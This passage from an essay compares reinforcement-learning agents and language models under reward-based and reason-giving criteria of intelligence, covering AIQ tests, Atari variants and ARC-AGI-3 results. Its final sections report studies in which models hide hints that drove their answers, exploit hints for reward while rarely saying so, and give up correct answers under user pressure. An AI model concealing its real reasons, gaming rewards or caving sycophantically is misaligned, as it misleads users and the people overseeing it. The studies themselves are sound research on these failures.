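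Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with new programs and found the same order. At 100,000 steps, MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower than in the original, and the other learners about one point lower. The original MC-AIXI settings were unknown, so Vadinský tried 840 combinations, which averaged 47.5. One group of settings, in which the agent looked only one step ahead, averaged 26.8. Another, in which it looked further ahead and explored less over time, averaged 51.9. Vadinský found that settings made more difference than the choice of method, so naming the learning method does not quite specify what was scored.

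The order of the agents also changed when Vadinský varied the number of available actions, although Legg and Veness had reported much the same results with 2, 10 and 20 possible symbols as with 5. Having more actions especially hurt MC-AIXI's performance, perhaps because its settings suited five. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) concluded that the test seems reliable but may not be complex enough, since the differences it finds between agents are small.

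Many of the environments are also poor tests. According to *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*, about 17% of the sampled programs return random rewards, so no agent can outperform another in them. For *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*, a master's thesis submitted in June 2026, Štipl measured the difficulty of 5,715 environments by searching for programs that do well in them. Environments easier than the median determined 70% of the AIQ score, which supports the complaint that the formula puts too much weight on toy problems. Štipl proposes giving each of 13 difficulty levels an equal share of the score, but this separated the agents significantly better on only one of the two reference machines tested.

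Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, later tested two more modern methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjust a policy directly, without a table of estimates. Developers have also used PPO to train language models on human feedback. With enough training, VPG and PPO both reached a maximum AIQ comparable to Q-learning's. In short trials they started lower, partly because they learn from what their current policy does, while Q-learning can reuse old experience. PPO improved faster than VPG in these trials. Both methods' results also depended on how many steps they collected before each update, so the score again applies to a method with particular settings.

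### Q-learning among Good and Evil

*Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) uses small mazes as environments, each with two to nine cells and randomly generated connections. Two characters called Good and Evil move around the maze, each repeating the same fixed sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, and Evil leaves negative ones. The maze never traps the agent, and random movement earns zero on average.

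In one eight-cell maze, Q-learning averaged about 0.625 per step, out of a maximum of 1, after 10,000 steps. A simple follower program, which moved into the cell of a character called Good whenever that cell was next to its own, averaged about 0.5. A program that could see where Good would go next reached about 0.83. Q-learning did well to beat the follower, because the follower's programmers had told it which character was Good. But over hundreds of mazes, Q-learning did worse as complexity rose, while the other programs' scores barely changed.

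Q-learning also had outside help before the test. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues fitted it to this kind of environment by trying 400 combinations of its two main settings, each on 1,000 random mazes. Its score is better described as a joint result of the algorithm and their tuning.

Legg and Veness note that human players did no better than Q-learning in environments of this kind. They suspect that the random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They are probably right, but that bias is a serious problem for a supposedly universal test. A person can learn chess, follow a recipe and argue about a tax bill, and Q-learning can do none of these without a great deal of engineering, so a test on which the two tie misses most of the difference between them.

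### Where the systems would rank

Nobody appears to have published an AIQ or comparable score for AlphaZero, MuZero or a language model. The frozen game networks would score zero because of how the test is designed, but the other rankings for these systems are guesses based on related ones.

MC-AIXI is the most useful guide to how MuZero's learning method would score, since both learn a model and search through it. We should expect MuZero to do well in long trials and badly in short ones. In *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, Dvořák found that two agents combining Q-learning with neural networks ranked near the top on the Algorithmic IQ test. In *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ*, Marek added Dyna-Q, which combines Q-learning with planning but is far simpler than MuZero.

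There is less evidence on language models. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports results for six coding agents in four obscure languages, including Brainfuck. Their Brainfuck scores ranged from 5.0 to 98.8, although the same agents scored similarly on mainstream coding tests. Writing a requested Brainfuck program is a different task from working out what a hidden one does from rewards alone, but the spread suggests that language models do not all belong at the same place in the ranking.

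A strong model with a harness that lets it write and run code can also write a Q-learning program and let that choose the actions. It should then score about as well as Q-learning, minus whatever reward it loses while setting up. This score would be legitimate because the formula doesn't restrict how an agent works inside, though some people would call it cheating.

| What we score | Does it fit the formal setting? | Likely place on the universal reading |
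|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's trained chess network | Yes, as a fixed rule, but it has moves only for chess | At the bottom, with an AIQ of zero |
| AlphaZero's learning method | No, because it needs the rules | None in general; high among board games with known rules |
| One of MuZero's trained networks | Yes, as a fixed rule for one game | At the bottom, with an AIQ of zero |
| MuZero's learning method | Mostly, if the environment restarts itself | High in long trials, low in short ones |
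| Language model without a harness | Only if someone turns rewards into text and text into actions | Above the frozen game networks, but weaker once the history is too long to read |
| Language model with a harness | Yes | Probably highest, if the model is strong |

The comparison most favourable to language models is between a language model in a harness and AlphaZero's chess network. Someone who prefers reinforcement learning can reply that the right comparison is with MuZero's learning method, which starts with no prior training, whereas the language model has already learned from trillions of words. Legg and Veness, following an earlier suggestion by Legg and Hutter, allow agents to train on sample environments before the test. Pretraining on text could count as preparation of that sort, but it might give the model an unfair advantage, because the code for the AIQ test is public and the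 model may have read it.

We could also score the language model's learning method by starting with random weights and giving it only actions, observations and rewards. Without text to learn from, it would never develop most of its impressive abilities, and MuZero's method would almost certainly score higher. So either kind of system can rank first by reward, depending on whether we score the trained system or its learning method.

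### Who is the speaker?

The normative criterion has a similar problem. Suppose an airline's chatbot falsely tells a passenger that she can apply for a discount after her flight. Something has made a claim without being entitled to it, but that could be the model, the particular conversation or the airline.

If the speaker is the model, meaning the trained weights, it is a very strange speaker, because it may tell one passenger that a discount exists while telling another that it doesn't. On Brandom's account it can't be entitled to both claims, and a model that talks to thousands of people at once will contradict itself constantly. Correcting it in one conversation also doesn't change what it says in the others. Viewed as a set of weights, a language model is more like AlphaZero's frozen network than its fluent answers suggest.

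The conversation, meaning the model together with the text so far, is a better candidate. When the passenger objects, it can give the grounds for its claim, notice that the airline's policy contradicts them and withdraw the claim. These abilities put language models above AlphaZero. But the conversation ends when she closes the window, and it may no longer exist if she returns a month later to demand her discount.

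The airline will still be there to apologize, pay and correct its website, and a court can make it do so. This case fits well with Leighton's view that the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy or rely on a model. But if the company is always the speaker, the chatbot and AlphaZero can no longer be ranked apart by their ability to give reasons. DeepMind could equally answer for AlphaZero's evaluation of a chess position, and its staff could explain the evaluation by going through the search. Both systems would then be instruments that a company uses, and the chatbot's ability to answer for itself would not affect its rank.

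Another possibility is a model with a harness that records its promises. This assistant could answer the passenger a month later, so it would be more like a person than either the weights or a single conversation is. When one copy of a model finds a fault in another copy's program, the choice also affects whether we describe this as two speakers exchanging reasons or as one speaker checking its own work.

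A claim can commit more than one party. When a human clerk promises a refund, the clerk may owe an explanation while the company owes the money. On Brandom's account there is also no official score, so people may agree about everything the machine did and still disagree about who must answer for its claim. The passenger may hold the chatbot in that conversation to what it said, a court may hold the airline to it, and an engineer may blame the model and retrain it. Scoring a system under the reward criterion is simpler in this respect, because we can test the frozen system and the learning method separately and report both numbers.

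## How the systems perform in unfamiliar environments

Neither criterion measures generality directly, so researchers have to test how many unfamiliar tasks a system can do. Language models' results on these tests changed so quickly in 2026 that they differed from month to month.

### Measuring generality

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on the mazes with Good and Evil, and several colleagues proposed measuring generality separately from capability. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot how often a system succeeds at each level. The area under this curve is the system's capability. The more sharply the curve drops, the more general the system is, and a perfectly general system does every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

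If there are ten tasks at each of four levels of difficulty, one system might do all twenty on the two easiest levels and none of the harder ones, while another does five on every level. Both do twenty tasks, so they are equally capable, but the first is more general. The second fails half of the easiest tasks but can do half of the hardest, so something other than difficulty must be holding it back. AlphaZero's chess network is like the second system, since it can beat a world-champion program but can't play noughts and crosses.

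The AI researcher François Chollet put more emphasis on learning, and in 2019 he proposed defining general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A developer can make a system very skilled at one task by giving it enough practice. AlphaZero, for example, practiced for 44 million games. A person who plays decently after a few hundred games has less skill but acquired it far more efficiently. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later started with Mike Knoop, builds its tests on this idea. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), an artificial general intelligence would be able to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

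Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale could measure general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of it as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But they see no neutral way to list and weight all the goals and environments. If one scheme gives a system a score of 3.56, another about as plausible will give it a very different score. People would do badly under some of these schemes, because we can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

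Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in ways people don't. So neither a silly mistake nor an excellent result on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence.

Their objection resembles the one about reference machines and has similar limits. It rules out a precise ranking, but we can still make some comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

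### Easier Atari games

An agent that has learned a game should be able to play an easier version of it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this on Atari games. Earlier researchers had mostly made the games harder, so an agent that failed might still have learned the original game properly.

The games' source code isn't public, so Blüml and colleagues altered the console's memory during play. They made *Freeway*, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, easier by stopping the cars. In *Kangaroo*, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player. In *Space Invaders*, they moved the player's shields one or three pixels to the right, which people often don't notice. They published more than 224 variations across over 33 games.

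The agents used several standard reinforcement-learning methods, including PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network). Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play. Around 130 people aged 18 to 73, recruited online, each played one game. They practised the original version for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and the altered version for 15 minutes.

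The people did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study. They did slightly worse at *Bank Heist*, where police cars now chased the player constantly but robberies were worth more, and clearly worse at *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. Most agents did much worse on most of the games. The best, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other standard methods lost even more. IMPALA was so good at the original games that its average on the altered ones was still above the human level.

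In *Pong*, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by looking at its opponent's paddle. Agents had learned to rely on this cue and played very well. When the opponent stood still after returning the ball, which should have made it easier to beat, the agents no longer had the cue and missed the ball.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and colours, instead of raw pixels. These agents coped well with changes of colour but still did badly when the rules changed. The best agent, which chose its moves with a decision tree, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

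The comparison was a little unfair to the agents. Their weights were fixed, whereas people could improve during their fifteen minutes of play. People also already knew that a stationary car won't run anyone over. But these differences don't explain why an agent that can dodge moving cars has trouble with parked ones. Blüml and colleagues did not test AlphaZero or MuZero, but MuZero's Atari networks would probably have had the same problem, because each had also trained on a single unchanging game.

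Blüml and colleagues take their results as evidence against the hypothesis that reward is enough. The results show that a high reward in one game is poor evidence of anything more general, so they count heavily against the narrow reading of the reward criterion. They are weaker evidence against Silver and colleagues, who were writing about a single environment as rich as the natural world. In ordinary *Pong*, an agent can earn all the available reward by watching the opponent's paddle, so it doesn't need to learn anything else. It would have had to learn to watch the ball if its opponents had sometimes stood still.

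### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests how well people and machines learn games they have never seen. Earlier versions used static puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it once. The new version also requires exploration, because an agent can find out what an action does only by trying it.

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a square. Nothing moves while the agent is thinking. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the agent doesn't get a list of the objects on the screen, the rules, a stated goal, or points for getting closer to the goal. Language models receive the grid as text, with a short instruction that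 begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." but doesn't explain what counts as winning.

In one of the published games, the player has to find the places on a map that change a symbol to match an object, then carry the symbol to that object. In another, the player changes the volumes of several objects until they reach certain heights. The first level of each game is easy enough to show how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

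The designers tried to exclude anything a player could know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures such as keys, and green doesn't mean "go". They assume only a basic understanding of objects, shapes, simple physics and the fact that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were really different, the designers tested whether both could be solved by one program less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

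Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. The typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. The human performance of 100% given in *ARC-AGI-3* means that at least two people completed each game, not that every tester could. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

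The score depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and use the count of someone near the middle as the baseline. To score an agent on the level, they divide the baseline by the agent's number of actions and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An agent that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, capped so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result.

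Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total score and the fifth 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15, or 40%. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person, so it can't win by trying everything.

This test is close in spirit to the reward criterion. It gives credit for reaching goals across many environments, and more credit for reaching them sooner, as Legg and Hutter's formula does when an environment's rewards shrink with time. Like their formula, it also ignores how much computing the agent does between moves. But it differs greatly in its choice of environments. Legg and Hutter wanted a set that didn't depend on human tastes, whereas ARC Prize deliberately selects games that people can solve. The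 test is therefore open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that such measures favour whatever humans happen to be good at. This makes it a poor test of intelligence in general, but a good way to find out what people can still do that machines can't.

### A small learner wins the preview

Before the launch, ARC Prize ran a month-long competition in the summer of 2025 with three published games and three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, an entry from Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%. It used a small neural network that learned during play to predict which actions would change the picture, and it favored those actions when exploring. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned what it could click on. The best entry that used a language model scored 8.04%.

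StochasticGoose, a small learning agent, beat every entry that used a language model, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) doesn't give scores for the leading models on their own, so the result doesn't show that it beat them. It also used far more actions, completing 18 levels with 255,964, while the best language-model entry completed 5 with 11,890. ARC Prize admitted that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search, and it made later games more resistant. The limit of five times the human number of actions would have prevented most of StochasticGoose's exploration.

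No entry that ARC Prize described used tree search through a learned model the way MuZero does. The closest was the runner-up, Blind Squirrel, which scored 6.71%. It mapped the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them, then trained a network to judge which actions led towards the next level. Unlike MuZero's model, which can predict situations it has never been in, the map recorded only what had already happened.

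MuZero's learning method could in principle play these games because, unlike AlphaZero's, it doesn't need to be given the rules, but it would probably do very badly. The games give a reward only for completing a level, and the designers checked that random play doesn't complete any level after the first, even in a million steps. A learner that begins with random moves would therefore face the same problem as in the example of the marker on the thousand-square row. StochasticGoose avoided this problem by learning from changes in the picture, which happen much more often than completed levels.

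### The scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the language models on the official leaderboard with a score of 0.5%. Google's best model scored 0.4%, OpenAI's 0.2% and xAI's 0.1%. These models could write working programs and discuss philosophy, but they could do almost nothing in the benchmark's games, which an ordinary person finishes in a few minutes.

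The table shows how the top scores rose from there, with a column for each of two kinds of harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
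| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, after OpenAI's July model and before its September one. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. ARC Prize attributed the model's lead to better logical reasoning.

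GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released at the start of September, completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves.

The December figures for the standard harness come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results the foundation announced on December 4. The November figures on ARC Prize's own list match the other column. Several more models were close behind the leaders, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%.

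Astra is efficient in its actions but expensive to run. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or around $340 a game. The people at the test centre cost at most about $20 a game, including a $5 bonus for each game they solved. People would still be well ahead if we counted the cost of thinking as well as the number of moves.

More seriously, the games may no longer have been unfamiliar by then. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, although nobody had told it the colours or mentioned the test. A developer could likewise generate thousands of small grid games and train a model on them. Near-perfect scores would then show skill at one kind of game, like AlphaZero's.

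Practice on similar games may not fully explain the rise from 0.5% to 100%. ARC Prize keeps the games it uses for official scores secret and designed them to be unlike the published ones. The models also did well at games outside the test. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from practice, which matters under Chollet's definition because a measure of efficiency is supposed to take practice into account.

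Researchers outside the big companies also turned to language models. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with a small learning network, but by June 2026 it led the public competition with a language model, Qwen 3.6, that plays by writing and running short programs. The second and third entries used language models too, as ARC Prize noted when it awarded the midyear prizes. Tufa Labs found that its model did worse with tools people had built for it than when it improvised.

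Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%. Another entry, which Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It ran on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. They learn from these notes while the model's weights stay fixed during a game, unlike StochasticGoose, which learned by adjusting its network.

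### What the criteria would have predicted

People offer both criteria as accounts of *general* intelligence, so it is fair to ask whether the systems that rank higher under each one also did better in unfamiliar games, even though a definition of intelligence doesn't strictly predict anything.

The normative criterion's prediction depends on which view of language models we accept. If they take part in giving reasons, or at least come closer to it than a game-playing agent does, they should have been ahead from the start, since a system that can state a rule can use it in a new situation. But in the summer of 2025, a small network that never asserted anything got further than entries built on language models that could discuss the games at length. By the following June, the prediction held, because all the leading entries used language models.

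The models' ability to make claims and answer objections changed much less than their scores. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could already have made all of Ana's moves in the conversation about the red cloth, and it scored 0.5%. This ability doesn't readily explain the differences between models later in the year either. According to ARC Prize, in October and November Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17%, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%, Claude Haiku 5.5 2.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. All four are language models that can give a reason when asked. Giving reasons may help a system become general, but it is not enough.

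The better models may also rank higher by the normative criterion because they are better at reasoning, which fits the descriptions of Opus 5 and Astra writing down rules and revising them. But a player can reason its way through a game without having to answer to anyone for its conclusions. If reasoning ability is what matters, the social part of Brandom's account, in which others challenge a claim and keep score, has no obvious role in these results.

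In March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while language models and game-playing networks were more or less tied at the bottom. The view that language models assert nothing implies the same ranking. By September the scores no longer matched that ranking, because Astra was using fewer moves than most people. But nothing that Fenoglio or Sparrow and Flenady consider important had changed, since the models were no more responsible for their claims than they had been in March.

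Under the universal reading of the reward criterion, the ranking of language models matches their ARC-AGI-3 results at every date. It could hardly do otherwise, because ARC-AGI-3 is itself a sample of environments with goals, so models rank low when they fail at the games and higher when they succeed. The results do rule out the idea that language models owe their high rank only to fluent talk, because since September the strongest models have also led when scored by results. This contradicts any prediction made in 2025 that such scoring would immediately end their lead.

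This holds more for the informal definition than for the formula. Like chess, each of these games would have a negligible weight in Legg and Hutter's sum. A language model's success at the games suggests higher universal intelligence mainly because the model can probably also handle the much simpler environments that dominate the sum. That seems a reasonable guess for a model that can work out a puzzle's rules from a few dozen moves, but nobody has checked it with the AIQ test.

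The narrow definition of intelligence was the least reliable. Under it, IMPALA and DQN rated highly because of their Atari scores, but those scores were a poor guide to how the agents performed on easier versions of the same games.

### Chess, mathematics and software

Chess is the one task in this comparison at which the older kind of system almost certainly still wins. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won, and Kimi K2 was eliminated for repeatedly attempting illegal moves. Current models are much better at planning, but a model that has to choose its moves by writing out its thoughts can consider only a few positions in the time the chess engine Stockfish takes to examine tens of millions.

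If the match rules allow tools, a language model in a harness can install Stockfish and copy its moves, just as it could write a Q-learning program for the AIQ test. Neither program can use a language model in this way, and as Chilson and Schwitzgebel say, even the cleverest chess program couldn't find its way to city hall.

The games leave out a lot of what models can do, and mathematics is the clearest example. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades. OpenAI was puzzled by this combination and found that the low score was partly due to a harness that kept erasing the model's earlier thinking. On the measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed, the system was very capable but had low generality, at least if we judge difficulty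 by what people find hard, because it solved a problem that had defeated experts but got stuck on puzzles that members of the public solved in a few minutes. By November, the strongest models no longer had this particular gap.

ARC Prize left mathematics out of the games to test reasoning without knowledge, because it thought that language models reason well only about subjects their training has covered. In its spring 2026 report, it argued that the models can automate work wherever they know enough about the subject and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics and programming. It concluded that the models were still tied to the tasks they had trained for, while human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge in this way.

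Scores since September are hard to reconcile with the strong version of that claim, since the games require almost no knowledge and the models now play them better than most people. By December ARC Prize was describing the models very differently, citing an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. According to Faisal, the foundation thinks these results draw on the same abilities as its games: finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. The foundation is now working on a fourth version, planned for early 2027, for tasks that need a new idea.

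Software falls between the games and mathematics. Many of the best entries in the competition play by writing programs, so programming skill now directly improves their scores. But unlike the games, repairing a large program for a customer requires reading what other people wrote, guessing what they meant, and finding out what the customer wants when the instructions are vague. AlphaZero and MuZero can't do this work, and success at grid puzzles is only indirect evidence that a language model will do it well.

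ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a common denominator of what real tasks demand, including novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. That is fair, but it leaves out the other people involved in real tasks, who may disagree. A mathematician who submits a proof has to explain any step that a referee doubts, and a programmer may have to tell a colleague why a change is safe. ARC-AGI-3 gives full marks to an agent that completes every level efficiently and does not require it to explain its moves.

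## Whether models stand by the reasons they give

Researchers can test much of what we expect from people who give reasons, even if philosophers never agree on whether a language model can owe anyone a reason. A stated reason should be what actually led the speaker to the claim. The speaker should drop the claim when someone raises a good objection, keep it when the objection is bad, and not claim more than the evidence supports. It would be hard to dismiss a model that did all of this as merely imitating text. If a model did none of it, it would be a poor candidate for the space of reasons on any reading of the normative criterion.

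### Unmentioned hints

A student who changes her answer from B to C after seeing a stolen answer key might write half a page of plausible chemistry to justify C, but the chemistry isn't why she changed her answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a similar test on language models that write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit such hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

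Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The five text hints changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the working acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

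These higher figures may not reflect better models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model. Judging the same answers differently, by keywords and then by a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

The hint about an earlier conversation is the most relevant one here, because it concerns an answer the model has supposedly committed itself to. It changed only about 11% of answers, compared with about 54% for the stolen key. When it did change an answer, the models acknowledged it just 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five hints. "I'm sticking with what I said before" would have been a reason, though a weak one, but the models usually adopted the old answer and wrote new arguments for it instead.

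Users also see less of a model's reasoning than Young's judge did. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young calls this suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But people can't challenge a reason that appears only in text they don't see.

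Leaving out a reason is different from giving a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in ordinary words has to omit most of what a network computes. Working mainly with small models, they took cases in which the chain of thought never mentioned the hint and replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the chain had affected the answers even though it omitted the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion and the model had 16 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Extra attempts made almost no difference when the hint was in the question's formatting. Some of the omissions are therefore just incompleteness, but a model that needs as many as 16 attempts to mention a hint is not very open about its reasons.

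Models sometimes give reasons that can't all be good, even when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested this by asking models, in separate conversations, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically said yes to both, with a coherent argument each time, apparently because they leaned towards "yes". The rate reached 13% for one commercial model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, so the strongest models of early 2025 rarely did this.

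### Changing the reason to see if the answer changes

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting? (2026)* tested whether models' decisions change when the facts behind their stated reasons change. The models had to decide whether to look for safety evidence before a deployment. Their stated reasons alone revealed little, because 92% to 100% of them appealed to expected value, the likely benefits weighed against the likely drawbacks. When the researchers altered details of such cases, decisions changed in the way the explanations implied 88% of the time for Claude Opus 4.8, 74% for GPT-5.5, 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for o3, although the samples were too small to rank the four models. The explanations never mentioned some of the changes that strongly affected the decisions.

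In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs (2026)*, the models had to edit a text themselves so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models did this better. Young had found almost no connection between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, so identifying what would change an answer may be a separate skill from mentioning what did. Prompting the models with rationales made their edits smaller and more like the ones people would choose, but less likely to change the decision, so an explanation can become more convincing while becoming less accurate.

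Training may help models stand by the reasons they give. *Did the Model Use That? (2026)* reports that models get better at telling whether they used a piece of information if they train on comparisons between their answers with and without it. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* describes training a model to explain its behaviour and propose experiments that would test the explanation. Anyone given both knows how to challenge the explanation, which is close to what Brandom's scorekeepers need.

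Willingness to admit a mistake is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)* had six models guess an author's age from writing, told them the true age and asked them to explain their errors. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when it did the task afresh. Each session started without the previous ones, so it could not learn from its earlier explanations. It is not known whether it would have done better with the correction still in view.

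### Caving to pressure

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models (2026)* measured how often models change an answer when a user questions it. Models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" When the user asserted something false, they changed 15% to 34% of their answers, and 13% to 27.5% of their initially correct judgments became incorrect. OpenAI's o3, the best reasoning model when users didn't push back, gave in to false assertions in 18% of trials.

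The question "Are you sure?" contains no evidence about the answer, but in ordinary conversation it often means that the other person has noticed something. It is reasonable to check the answer again and to change it if the check turns up a mistake, but unreasonable to give up a correct answer without finding anything wrong with it.

*Talked Out of the Truth (2026)* tested five kinds of pressure on five models that process images and text. When the pressure continued over several turns, the most effective kind ("statement") got the models to adopt the wrong answer 51.69% of the time. Appeals to authority and to other people's opinions came next, and the user's own belief or conviction had the least effect. The pressure also affected the models' reasoning. When it was first applied, Mistral-Small-4's reasoning shifted towards the wrong answer in 61.4% of cases, averaged over the five kinds.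 Shifted reasoning is worse than agreement alone because it also gives the user an argument for the mistake.

Deferring to someone can also be the right response to evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating? (2026)* describes a way to distinguish this from sycophancy. Some prompts contain a user's unsupported opinion, while others cite an independent source and state how often it is right. A model that weighs evidence should be more likely to follow a source that is right 90% of the time than one right 40% of the time. On a question with four options, it should ignore a source that is right 25% of the time, since random guessing would do as well. Other prompts set the user's opinion against a university professor's to see which the model follows.

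A system that ignored every objection would get a perfect score on tests of whether models cave. AlphaZero, for example, can't be talked out of a move by any argument, good or bad. A fair test of the normative criterion would mix sound objections with unsound ones and give credit for telling them apart.

### One answer from Claude

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad used Brandom's concepts to test a single answer from Claude Sonnet. In November 2025, he asked Claude whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude replied that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that these companions carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that governments should regulate them instead of banning them. Muhammad counts these as four commitments, with the first three supporting the conclusion.

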